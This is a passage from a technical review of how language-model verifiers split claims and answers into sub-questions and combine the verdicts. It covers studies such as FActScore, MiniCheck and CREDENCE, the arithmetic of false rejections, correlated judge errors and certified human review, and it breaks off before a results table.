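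The Apodex Team's results don't establish how well narrow verification works. On FrontierFinance, a set of financial research tasks, the full team of agents scored 54.3 and a single agent scored 48.7. But the agents in the team also divided up the work and searched in parallel, so the difference can't be attributed to the verifiers alone.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

Wording affects the answer even when the model cannot see the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open questions with yes-or-no questions that contained the claim being checked. With the factored version on Wikipedia categories, open questions led to lists that were 22% correct, compared with 19% for yes-or-no questions. The test had only 55 lists, so this difference is weak evidence by itself. But in examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to confirm the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it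 was true.

An open question can contain a false assumption. "In which year did Oberlin win the Lindqvist Medal?" takes for granted that she won it, which linguists call a presupposition. If she never won, the correct response is to reject the question, but a model may simply supply a year.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025), in *If We May De-Presuppose*, give the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model that splits this claim may ask which Bollywood movie won the Oscar that year. The first Oscars were in 1929, so the question rests on an event that didn't happen. Their method adds a step in which a language model rewrites each question as a short series:

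1. Was there an Oscar in 1928?
2. If so, did a Bollywood movie win it?
3. If so, which one?

The verifier then reads the questions together with the evidence and gives a verdict on the claim. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tested this with three prompts on each of three sets of claims: biomedical claims, a smaller sample of those claims, and claims from Wikipedia. In all nine comparisons, plain sub-questions raised balanced accuracy over a verifier without questions, by 0.5 to 5.7 points. Removing the presuppositions from the sub-questions added up to one more point in six comparisons, made no difference in one, and lowered accuracy by up to 1.8 points in two.

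So most of the benefit came from asking questions at all. The method also aimed to make the verdict depend less on the prompt, and plain questions did this about as well as rewritten ones. On the full set of biomedical claims, accuracy varied across the three prompts by 5.2 points without questions, 1.5 points with plain questions and 1.8 points with rewritten ones.

These averages may understate the benefit of the rewriting step. Most claims probably contain no false presupposition, so even a perfect method would change few verdicts. Roy Dipta and Ferraro also didn't check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions. A test on claims chosen for their false presuppositions would be more informative.

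They also tried having a model answer every question before the verifier gave its verdict. This often reduced accuracy, and they suggest that wrong intermediate answers misled the verifier. Writing good questions about a long document is easier than answering them correctly, and a verifier given a wrong answer instead of the evidence is unlikely to notice the error.

Some questions avoid both problems. For example, "Which prizes did Oberlin win?" does not mention the Lindqvist Medal or assume that she won it, so a verifier can answer it from a biography and then compare the answer with the claim.

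### Questions that a program should answer

Ordinary software can answer some sub-questions exactly. It can check whether a quotation appears word for word in the document, whether a link opens, whether a date falls within the required period and whether the figures in a column add up to the stated total. A program gives the same result every time, and when it is wrong, a person can find the faulty rule, whereas a language model answering the same question might misread a digit.

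The Apodex Team applies this principle to the tasks it uses for training. For each number that counts towards a grade, either code must recompute it from an authoritative source or a record must trace it to an actual document. For programming tasks based on real software repairs, one group of tests must fail before the repair and pass after it, while a second group must pass both times. When a task isn't based on a real repair, the team also looks for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. A test program can be exact and still check the wrong thing, especially if the same model wrote the task, the tests and the sample solution.

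*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, reports on VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against companies' official filings. VeriFin passes the arithmetic to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92. These counts do not include correct claims that the systems rejected.

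A program can usually answer only part of a sub-question. It can find a quotation in a report, but it can't determine whether the quotation supports the conclusion the solver drew from it. It is sensible to run the exact checks first, then give a model the passage and the claim and ask whether the passage supports the claim. If the page won't open, the verifier can return "not found" instead of guessing.

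### How FActScore works

Fact-checking involves many questions of this last kind. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into single facts, as described earlier, and look for support for each one in a chosen source. They call these atomic facts, and the score is simple:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts in the text

Min and colleagues applied it to biographies written by three AI systems, checking the facts against Wikipedia. Human evaluators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and PerplexityAI at 71.5%. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single verdict on a sentence would often have been misleading.

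The score relies on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. The second is a serious limitation for a verifier that has to accept or reject an answer. If a biography of Oberlin contained 30 facts and only the date of her monograph was wrong, it would score 97%, even if the user had asked for that date.

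Like other checks of stated claims, FActScore also doesn't measure what a text leaves out, so a biography with only three safe facts can score 100%. This didn't matter much for its original purpose of comparing how often models invent things, but it matters when a verifier has to judge whether an answer is complete.

### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested what happens when completeness counts. A judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to call the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang wrote four prompts of similar detail:

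- Whole answer: judge the candidate by a rubric covering correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to the influence of style, without splitting it.
- Split answer: list the claims in the candidate and look for each one in the reference.
- Split reference: list the claims in the reference and look for each one in the candidate.
- Split both: do both and return all the lists.

The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference answer. In TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, the other candidate was false. In ASQA, whose questions have several possible readings, and QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, the other candidate gave only half of the answers, so it was incomplete but not false.

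Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite acted as judges. Sonnet received only the first two prompts. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the judges.

| Prompt | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Split answer | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Split reference | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% | 95.5–98.5% |
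| Split both | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% | 96.8–98.0% |

Every judge did better with the whole-answer prompt than with the split-answer prompt, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on ASQA and 1.75 to 7 points on QAMPARI. Splitting the answer also used more tokens on both datasets. With the split-answer prompt, GPT-4.1 scored only 56.5% on ASQA, where calling every candidate "supported" would have scored 50%. It recognized only 16% of the half-answers as partial, because every claim in a half-answer is in the reference and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing.

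Splitting the reference produces a list of what the candidate should contain. With a prompt that did this, GPT-4.1 recognized 87% of the half-answers, and all three judges that used it scored 12.5 to 21.3 points higher on ASQA than they did with the whole-answer prompt. It used 28% to 29% more tokens than the whole-answer prompt. Splitting both the reference and the candidate used many more tokens and did worse on ASQA than splitting the reference alone.

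On TruthfulQA, the first two prompts ranked in the opposite order. Splitting the answer was slightly better for all four judges, by 0.5 to 3.25 points, although the difference was clear only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet. The wrong candidates in this dataset contain false statements, and checking the claims one by one seems to help a judge notice them.

The whole-answer rubric mentioned completeness and the main split-answer prompt did not, but this difference does not seem to fully explain the ASQA result. Zhang also tried a split-answer prompt that asked for completeness, on a sample of 50 candidates. Opus scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the whole-answer prompt.

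The ranking also depends on what counts as a correct verdict. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates and disagreed with the automatic labels on nine, all from ASQA. In one case, the candidate gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. Zhang considered the candidate correct but incomplete. Under these looser labels, splitting the answer ranked first and splitting the reference ranked last for each of the three judges compared, though the top two prompts differed by only one or two candidates.

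Splitting the reference can also be too strict. When Opus and Sonnet wrote their own answers to 50 ASQA questions, judges using this prompt called most of the full answers incomplete. Some may well have been, but a good answer doesn't have to repeat everything in one reference. When there is no reference, the requirements in the question can take its place, as in the check of Oberlin.

All four prompts asked for everything in one response, an approach that worked much worse than separate checks in the number triangle experiment. Zhang's results therefore show which list a judge should write when it has a single call. They don't measure how well a decomposed check works when each claim gets its own call and its own evidence.

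### Matching evidence to each part

Separate calls create a new difficulty, because each one needs the right evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*. They took 399 complex rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators judged each sub-claim and marked the sentences in news articles that supported their judgment. The researchers then used Qwen3-14B, an open model, to classify the rumours as true or false, varying the material in its prompt. F1 here is the average of the scores for true and false rumours.

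| Material in the prompt | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim and all its evidence | 0.56 | 61% |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, all evidence repeated for each | 0.59 | 61% |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.63 | 66% |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, all evidence repeated | 0.58 | 63% |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, matching evidence | 0.55 | 62% |
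| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, matching evidence | 0.60 | 64% |
| Sub-claims with the model's own verdicts, all evidence repeated | 0.43 | 44% |

The only clear gain came when people supplied both matching evidence and correct verdicts in the prompt, and a verifier in ordinary use has neither. With matching evidence but no verdicts, F1 was slightly lower than when the model judged the whole claim, so short extracts alone weren't enough for the model to combine the parts.

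When the model supplied its own verdicts and each sub-claim came with matching evidence, it did about as well as on whole claims, or slightly better. With all the evidence repeated after every sub-claim, its balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. These two results came from a smaller test set and varied more between runs, but they still suggest that finding the right passage for each part can matter more than splitting the claim.

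Repeating the evidence also hurt performance on MMM-Fact, which has several sources for each claim. Splitting claims without verdicts or matching passages lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69. It made no clear difference on COVID-Fact, which has one source per claim.

Evidence for a claim can also be outside the page about its subject. When Min and colleagues reviewed 30 facts that their annotators had called unsupported, they found that three had been mislabelled. One was the statement that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which appears on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper but not on its page about Arbore. A verifier that looks only at the subject's page would reject this true claim.

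### Short claims and lost context

Splitting a short claim may be unnecessary if the verifier already has the right document. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) tested this on ten datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a sentence. Most of the sentences came from language models and contained two to four facts. The verifier checked each fact separately and accepted the sentence only if all of them passed.

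Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% and its cost from $107 to $212. The accuracy of seven smaller checkers changed by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. The model that Tang and colleagues had trained to check whole sentences against documents fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. They concluded that splitting wasn't worth its cost for this kind of checking, though it might still be necessary for finding the documents.

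In one of their examples, a summary says that airlines consider weather and labor problems to be beyond their control, but that experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert disputes only the part about labor. Splitting the summary into four facts produces a separate, false statement that experts disagree about the weather. A good model can also find this error in the full sentence, and the overall results suggest that it usually does about as well either way. Like the smallest number triangles, a sentence with only two to four facts contains little to overlook.

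Splitting also separates statements from the text that makes them clear. The usual remedy is to replace pronouns with names, as Magomere and colleagues' splitter does and the splitting prompt in *FactReasoner* (2025) requires. Tang and colleagues tested a similar step by having GPT-4 add any missing context to sentences. On the seven datasets where context could matter, this changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences. It didn't improve any checker's average accuracy and lowered some by up to 1.4 points. Tang and colleagues think models can often guess the missing context when given the right document, and that the step matters more when a verifier has to search for one.

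A name doesn't always restore enough context. If there are two Marta Oberlins, as in the earlier example, a verifier that answers each sub-question in a separate context may find one woman for the first question and the other for the next, and pass both. Separate contexts stop errors from spreading between answers, but they also prevent any single call from comparing the two women. Each question must therefore include an identifying detail, such as a date of birth or a library identifier, or a later step must confirm that all the evidence concerns the same person.

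### Questions about side issues

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham and colleagues, 2025) found that sub-questions can also distract a verifier. The study used QuanTemp, a set of real claims involving numbers or dates, each labelled true, false or conflicting. Llama 3.1 8B produced ten lines of reasoning about each claim, and a small model trained to select the best one made the choice. Adding yes-or-no sub-questions lowered the average F1 over the three labels from 53.2 to 51.8. When a majority vote replaced the trained model, the scores were almost equal, at 46.2 without sub-questions and 46.4 with them.

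The loss was concentrated in conflicting claims, where F1 fell from 40.3 to 35.2. F1 for false claims rose by about one point. Chungkham and colleagues attribute the overall loss to sub-questions about aspects that weren't central to the claim, which led the model away from reasoning that had been correct. They also argue that the sub-questions added little because ten separate lines of reasoning already cover different aspects of a claim.

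The model was easily distracted even without sub-questions. One claim was that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave the same figure, and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as contradictory and labelled the claim conflicting. Its reasoning went wrong in this or a similar way for about a third of a sample of 100 claims.

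A sub-question such as "Do all the sources give the same figure?" would have made this mistake more likely. "How many shillings is 3,718 million dollars at the 2021 exchange rate?" would have helped, and a program could have answered it. One way to screen sub-questions before answering them is to drop any for which neither possible answer would change the verdict on the claim.

### True parts that make a false whole

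A text can mislead even when every part of it is true. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example of a claim that someone has never lost a game of chess, which is true even if they have never played. Splitting this claim doesn't help because it contains only one fact, and that fact is correct.

Facts that are each correct can still mislead when combined. Suppose a report says, "The town lowered its speed limit in April 2024. Road deaths fell from 40 in 2023 to 30 in 2024." A verifier that checks the month of the change and both totals finds them all correct and gives the report a perfect score. Most readers would conclude that the lower limit saved lives. But the monthly records show 16 deaths from January to March 2023 and 6 in the same months of 2024. From April to December there were 24 in each year, so the whole decrease came before the new limit took effect.

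If the report had said that deaths fell "because of" the new limit, a careful splitter could have kept the causal claim as a separate sub-question. Here the report leaves readers to make the connection, so no sentence contains the false claim. The survey *SoK* similarly separates unsound claims from misleading ones. A claim can follow soundly from its evidence and still mislead, because readers infer more than the evidence supports. The survey also found no criterion in the research it covered that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split into atomic parts.

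True parts can mislead simply because of their order. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark of misleading videos, includes a review of a plant-care product. The original reviewer mentioned minor flaws but recommended the product. Someone then moved the later footage of healthy plants to the beginning, so that the product seemed to have ruined them. AI models given videos like this one often produced detailed reports on branding, subtitles and small visual oddities but missed the false story.

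A verifier can guard against this by writing at least one question about what a reader would conclude from the whole text. For the speed limit, that question is "Did deaths fall after April 2024?", which the verifier can check directly against the monthly records. The verifier can only think of this question by reading the sentences together before splitting them.

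## Combining the verdicts: how errors in the parts add up

After a verifier answers its sub-questions, it has to combine the findings into one verdict. Some findings will be wrong, and the combination rule determines how much a wrong one matters. When every part of an answer must hold, the obvious rule is to reject the answer if any part fails. This rule can catch an error in any part, but it also rejects a correct answer after a single false alarm.

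### The arithmetic of many checks

Suppose an answer has n parts, all of them sound, and each check wrongly fails a sound part with probability f. If the checks err independently, all n parts pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the verifier rejects the right answer with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A verifier would reject 18% of right answers with ten parts if f, the share of sound parts it wrongly rejects, is 2%, and 40% if f is 5%.

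Now suppose one of the ten parts is wrong, and its check catches the error 80% of the time. The verifier accepts the answer only if that check misses the error and the other nine raise no false alarm, which has probability 0.2 × (1 − f)⁹. Error recall is therefore 83% when f is 2% and 87% when f is 5%. Recall exceeds 80% because the verifier sometimes misses the error but rejects the answer anyway over a false alarm on a sound part. Someone who tried to repair the answer in those cases would start in the wrong place.

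The same calculation for other numbers of parts, still with one bad part in each wrong answer, gives these rates:

| Parts | Right answers rejected, f = 2% | Right answers rejected, f = 5% | Wrong answers rejected, f = 2% | Wrong answers rejected, f = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 19% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 83% | 87% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 89% | 95% |

With 30 parts and f at 5%, the verifier rejects most answers, correct or incorrect. To keep false rejections of whole answers at 5%, f could be no higher than 0.17%. Splitting an answer more finely therefore helps only if the smaller questions are much easier to answer correctly.

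Results from checking OlympiadBench solutions paragraph by paragraph fit this pattern. The solutions average nearly nine paragraphs, and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 64.6% of the correct ones. If its false alarms were independent and equally likely in each paragraph, f would be about 5%. Qwen2.5-32B accepted 79.9%, which implies an f of about 2.5% under the same assumptions. Both models were fairly reliable on single paragraphs but still rejected a large share of correct solutions.

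A high false rejection rate can be acceptable if rejected answers are easy to replace. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right, each wrong one has one bad part among ten, and f is 5%. The verifier accepts 479 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 80% before the check. It also rejects 321 right answers, which make up nearly two-thirds of its rejections. That may suit a system that can easily generate another answer, but it would waste the time of an expert who had to reread every rejected answer.

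Repeating each check can reduce the false alarms. If the verifier checks each of the ten parts three times and takes the majority, f falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of catching the bad part rises from 80% to 90%. The verifier would then reject only 7% of right answers. This works only if the verifier makes different mistakes each time it checks a part.

### When checks share errors

Errors can be shared in two ways. One verifier may make related mistakes on several parts of an answer, or several verifiers may make the same mistake on one part.

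Related mistakes on different parts can make false rejections less frequent. If a verifier misreads an answer's notation and wrongly fails all ten parts, it still rejects only one answer. Whether or not the errors are related, the chance of at least one false alarm is between f and n × f. For ten parts and an f of 5%, that range is 5% to 50%, and the 40% from the formula is toward the upper end.

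When a verifier's mistakes are related, a wrong answer is more likely to pass. Suppose an answer has three bad parts and the verifier misses each one 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, it would miss all three only 0.8% of the time. But if all three parts come from one false source that the verifier relies on, it could miss them all 20% of the time, and checking more claims from that source would add little.

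Several verifiers judging the same item often make the same mistake too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

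effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 items, r was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

A panel of nine judges reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating the judges' error patterns, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy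 and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. But item difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on this dataset. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when models chose the better of two responses. Its ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and neither model family, prompt style nor the random seed used in training explained the shared errors.

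Adding a check that uses different evidence may help more than adding another model. If nine models give the wrong year for Marta Oberlin's monograph from memory, a tenth will probably do the same, but checking the library catalogue could settle the question. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that averages such as the number of effective judges may not show this benefit, because a different kind of evidence matters most on the few items where the vote is close.

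### Requirements and trade-offs

A verifier can reject an answer if any part fails, but it can also average the scores for the parts, give some parts more weight, or have a model read all the findings and form an overall impression. The right choice depends on whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another.

In an invented example, two leaflets explain how to take a medicine, and a verifier scores each from 0 to 1 on four points:

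| | Dose | Warnings | Clarity | Tone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Leaflet B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.73 |

Leaflet A has the higher average even though it gives the wrong dose. Doubling the weight of the dose would put leaflet B ahead, but enough extra points for style could reverse the order again. A sensible rule is to reject any leaflet that fails on the dose or the warnings, since no amount of clarity makes up for a wrong dose. The remaining leaflets can then be ranked by a weighted sum of clarity and tone, because strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

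An average can also serve as a strict rule. FineVerify averages its scores but stops searching only when a candidate scores 1, which requires every part to pass.

With ten parts and an f of 5%, allowing one failure cuts the share of right answers rejected from 40% to 9%. But if a wrong answer has only one bad part, error recall falls from 87% to 31%, because catching that part is no longer enough to reject the answer. Rechecking the failed part with better evidence is safer than ignoring it.

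### A rule with three labels

Fact-checkers also need a rule for parts that they can't settle. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split claims into parts, compare each part with retrieved evidence, and combine the labels as follows:

1. If any part is refuted, the whole claim is refuted.
2. Otherwise, if any part is uncertain, the whole claim is uncertain.
3. Otherwise, the claim is supported.

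The "uncertain" label distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim, but the chance of at least one "uncertain" verdict still grows with the number of parts, as it does for false alarms. If a verifier has a 5% chance of failing to find evidence for each part, independent of the others, it will label at least one part "uncertain" in about 40% of true ten-part claims.

In one example, two claims describe how a gene variant called APOE4 affects lab-grown neurons. According to both claims, the variant raises the production of one protein and changes another. According to one claim, this delays the degeneration of certain neurons, but according to the other, this causes the degeneration. When the verifier judged each claim whole, it supported both, although they contradict each other. When the claims were split into parts, it supported all three parts of one claim but refuted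 the last part of the other. A majority vote over the parts would still have supported both claims, by three to none and two to one.

Tran and colleagues compared three approaches on five public sets of claims, using the same model as the verifier each time. The table shows accuracy:

| Claims | Not split | Split with FActScore's prompt | Split with CREDENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 80.9% | 90.0% |
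| PubHealth | 68.8% | 68.6% | 69.9% |
| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 49.4% | 71.2% |

The large gain on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, should be interpreted cautiously. By the paper's count, 124 of the 188 claims are false, so a verifier that refuted everything would score 66%, above the 54.1% for unsplit claims. A rule that refutes a claim if any one part is refuted makes refutation more likely, which is an advantage on such a set. Only 12% of the claims joined separate assertions with a word such as "and", so splitting at those words can't explain a gain of 26 points.

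It is also unclear which rule produced these figures. According to the description of the experiment, the most common label among the parts decided the verdict, but the discussion of SciFact gives the three-step rule and states that it is not a majority vote.

### When people agree on the parts and disagree on the whole

When qualities trade off, people may give different verdicts even if nobody has misjudged the parts. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed seven people pairs of responses to the same message. In one pair, the message is from a user who says that someone stole all their lamps in the night and that they may have looked gloomy, then asks how they really felt. One response is a pun, "absolutely de-lighted". The other expresses sympathy and suggests reporting the theft to the police.

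All seven people found the pun funnier and the sympathetic response more empathetic. When asked which was better overall, four chose the sympathetic response, two chose the pun, and one didn't choose. They agreed on each quality but weighted the two differently. Checking the humor and empathy again wouldn't settle the disagreement, because which response is better depends on whether the user wanted a joke.

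Across 21 cases, the seven people agreed with one another on 92.8% of the comparisons of single qualities and on 57.6% of the overall choices. The gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues picked cases on which language models had disagreed overall and asked about only two or three qualities in each.

A much larger study of 21 language models found the same pattern, except on correctness and factual accuracy. Excluding two models that were strongly influenced by the order of the responses, pairs of models that preferred different responses still agreed on 85.9% of individual qualities. But across all 21 models, agreement in such cases was only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy. The models agreed least on some of the qualities that a verifier most needs to get right, and a disagreement about these usually means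 that one model is wrong.

When qualities trade off against each other, a weighted sum makes the priorities visible and adjustable. Cao and colleagues kept each model's judgments on 87 qualities fixed and learned new weights from examples with known preferences. Average agreement with known preferences on new examples rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. They also compared a learned weighting of six qualities with a prompt that listed the same six for the model to consider. The weighting was more accurate for three of four models and about equally accurate for the fourth. A model that reads the list and forms an overall impression can still apply its own priorities.

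### Averaging noisy scores

Averaging can also make sense when all the parts must hold, if the goal is to rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, a coding agent's work must meet all three criteria to be correct. But the verifier was meant to score a successful run above a failed run of the same task, and its scores were noisy. Averaging cancels some of the noise, while ranking by the lowest of the three scores would let one inaccurate score decide the result. The average ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly, about two points more than the best single criterion.

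Repeating the same evaluation 16 times and averaging the scores gave a similar improvement, from 74.7% to about 77.5%, with most of the gain coming from the early repeats. Averaging reduces random variation but not consistent bias, and the repeated evaluations tended to make the same mistakes on harder examples.

A verifier also loses information if it rounds scores before combining them. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, such as 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* uses the average, 4.4, instead of the most likely score, 4. On one database task, using the most likely score on a five-point scale tied a successful run with a failed one in 88 of 100 evaluations and ranked the successful run higher in the other 12. Breaking the ties by coin toss would raise the 12 to about 56. Averaging removed the ties, ranking the successful run higher in 69 evaluations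 and the failed run higher in 31. With a 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23.

### Reviews by a person who can make mistakes

The formula for false rejections assumes that errors are independent and that their rates are known. Zhang and colleagues replace these assumptions with limits on how often each step can go wrong. In their setup, a person reviews one fixed claim by questioning a language model. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The review ends in rejection as soon as one check fails, or if the rounds run out.

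The model uses three numbers for each round:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest language model supplies what the check needs.

To catch a false claim, the check must be able to expose the error and the person must carry it out correctly. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most

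p = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at 1. Each passed check multiplies the total by 1/p, where p is the chance that a false claim passes the check. They accept the claim when the total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of a false acceptance. If δ is 5%, the total must reach 20. If each check exposes half of all false claims, a person who never makes a mistake doubles the total with each pass and needs five passes. A person who is 90% reliable needs six, because five bring the total only to 19.9.

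This rule limits the probability of accepting a false claim to δ, however cleverly the language model answers. This guarantee is called soundness. When the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most p. A pass multiplies the total by 1/p and a failure sets it to zero, so the total's average never rises above its starting value of 1. A total that can't be negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being 20 or more. A standard theorem extends this bound to the highest value the total ever reaches, so the limit holds for the whole review.

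The other guarantee, completeness, concerns true claims. A true claim is sure to survive a round if the language model responds adequately and the person carries out the check correctly, so it survives with probability at least a × c. For a review of n rounds, Zhang and colleagues multiply the figures for each round:

Rₙ = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Cₙ = a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₙcₙ

Rₙ is the highest chance that a false claim passes every round, and Cₙ is the lowest chance that a true claim does. If a and c are the same in every round, Cₙ equals the earlier (1 − f)ⁿ, where 1 − f = a × c.

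Neither guarantee requires the rounds to be independent, but each limit must hold regardless of what happened earlier in the review, even if the language model gives accurate answers in a form that makes the person more likely to make a mistake. An average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish this.

### How long a review should be

More rounds make false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common, so a review can be too short or too long. In one of their examples, Zhang and colleagues aim for at most 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections. Each check exposes 80% of false claims when the person carries it out correctly. The person is 98.5% reliable in the first round and 0.1 percentage points less reliable in each later one. Their formulas give these limits:

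| Rounds | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | no |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | yes |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | yes |
| 11 | under 0.00001% | 80.1% | yes |
| 12 | under 0.00001% | 78.0% | no |

Any length from 2 to 11 rounds meets both targets. The paper calls such a review certified, meaning that the limits guarantee the result. A review of 12 rounds might also meet the targets, but the formulas don't guarantee it.

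A person who asks more questions has less time for each, so the paper also divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the rounds. With a total effort of 20, in arbitrary units, reviews of two to four rounds meet both targets, and with 180, reviews of two to ten rounds do. The extra effort helps only the longer reviews, because two rounds were already enough to limit false acceptances.

### When small checks beat one whole check

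A person could also spend all the effort on one check of the whole claim. If the check is exact, it misses a false claim only when the person makes a mistake. For a person who is 94% reliable, the formulas allow a false acceptance rate as high as 6%. Smaller checks may each expose fewer errors, but requiring a claim to pass several of them can lower that limit.

Proposition 3 of the paper sets out when the small checks have the advantage. They must meet both targets while the whole check, with the same total effort, misses at least one. The paper models the person's reliability as

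c = g × e^(−load / r)

Here g rises with effort and expertise, and r rises with expertise. The load is the cognitive load, or how much the person has to read and keep in mind. Splitting the effort cannot raise g, so decomposition can do better only if each small check has a sufficiently lower load than the whole check.

In the paper's worked example, two people check a claimed product of two 20×20 matrices. The targets are at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections. One person recomputes the whole product with 120 units of effort, while the other runs five rounds of Freivalds' test with 24 units per round.

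| | Whole product | Five rounds of Freivalds' test |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed load of each check | 0.20 | 0.010 to 0.014 |
| Reliability of each check | 93.8% | 99.1% to 99.2% |
| False claims accepted, at most | 6.2% | 3.3% |
| True claims accepted, at least | 93.8% | 91.1% |
| Meets both targets? | no | yes |

The whole check narrowly misses the target for false acceptances. The small checks meet both targets, but only with exactly five rounds. With four, the limit on false acceptances is 6.5%, and with six, the guarantee for true claims falls below 90%. Each small check also has to be 98.9% reliable, compared with 95% for the whole check, because a true claim has to pass all five.

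This result depends on the loads, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If the whole check had a load of 0.10 instead of 0.20, it would accept at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones. It would meet both targets and guarantee a higher acceptance rate for true claims than the five small checks do.

The amount of arithmetic supports the assumed loads less than one might expect. Computing the whole product takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, and one round of Freivalds' test takes 2,340, about a seventh as many. If load were proportional to arithmetic, each small check would have a load of 0.03 instead of about 0.012, and the guarantee for true claims would be about 89%, just short of the target. Load may well not be proportional to arithmetic, but the result is sensitive to the assumed loads.

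Splitting the effort also loses no accuracy in the example, because the paper's formula caps g at 0.995 and both 24 and 120 units of effort are enough to reach that cap. A person working under time pressure might lose accuracy when each check gets only a fifth of the effort.

Easy checks are not enough if each one provides little evidence. The paper describes a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If a person checks one random requirement per round with 90% reliability, a schedule would have to pass 332 rounds to limit false acceptances to 5%. At that reliability, the formulas guarantee a right schedule only a near-zero chance of passing that many rounds. Checking all 100 requirements once would settle the question if the person made no mistakes. But to guarantee that at least 80% of right schedules pass, the person would have to get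 each check right about 99.8% of the time, so a program that compares the times would be a better choice.

### Simulations with two models

The paper's experiments used language models, with no human participants. One model proposed and defended an answer, and a second accepted it, rejected it or challenged its weakest part. The second model didn't have to follow prescribed checks or the evidence rule, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. The experiments therefore show how well freely chosen questions separated right answers from wrong ones, but they don't test the guarantees.

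The results varied with the models and the questions. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the solver's first answer without any change to it, on 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam:

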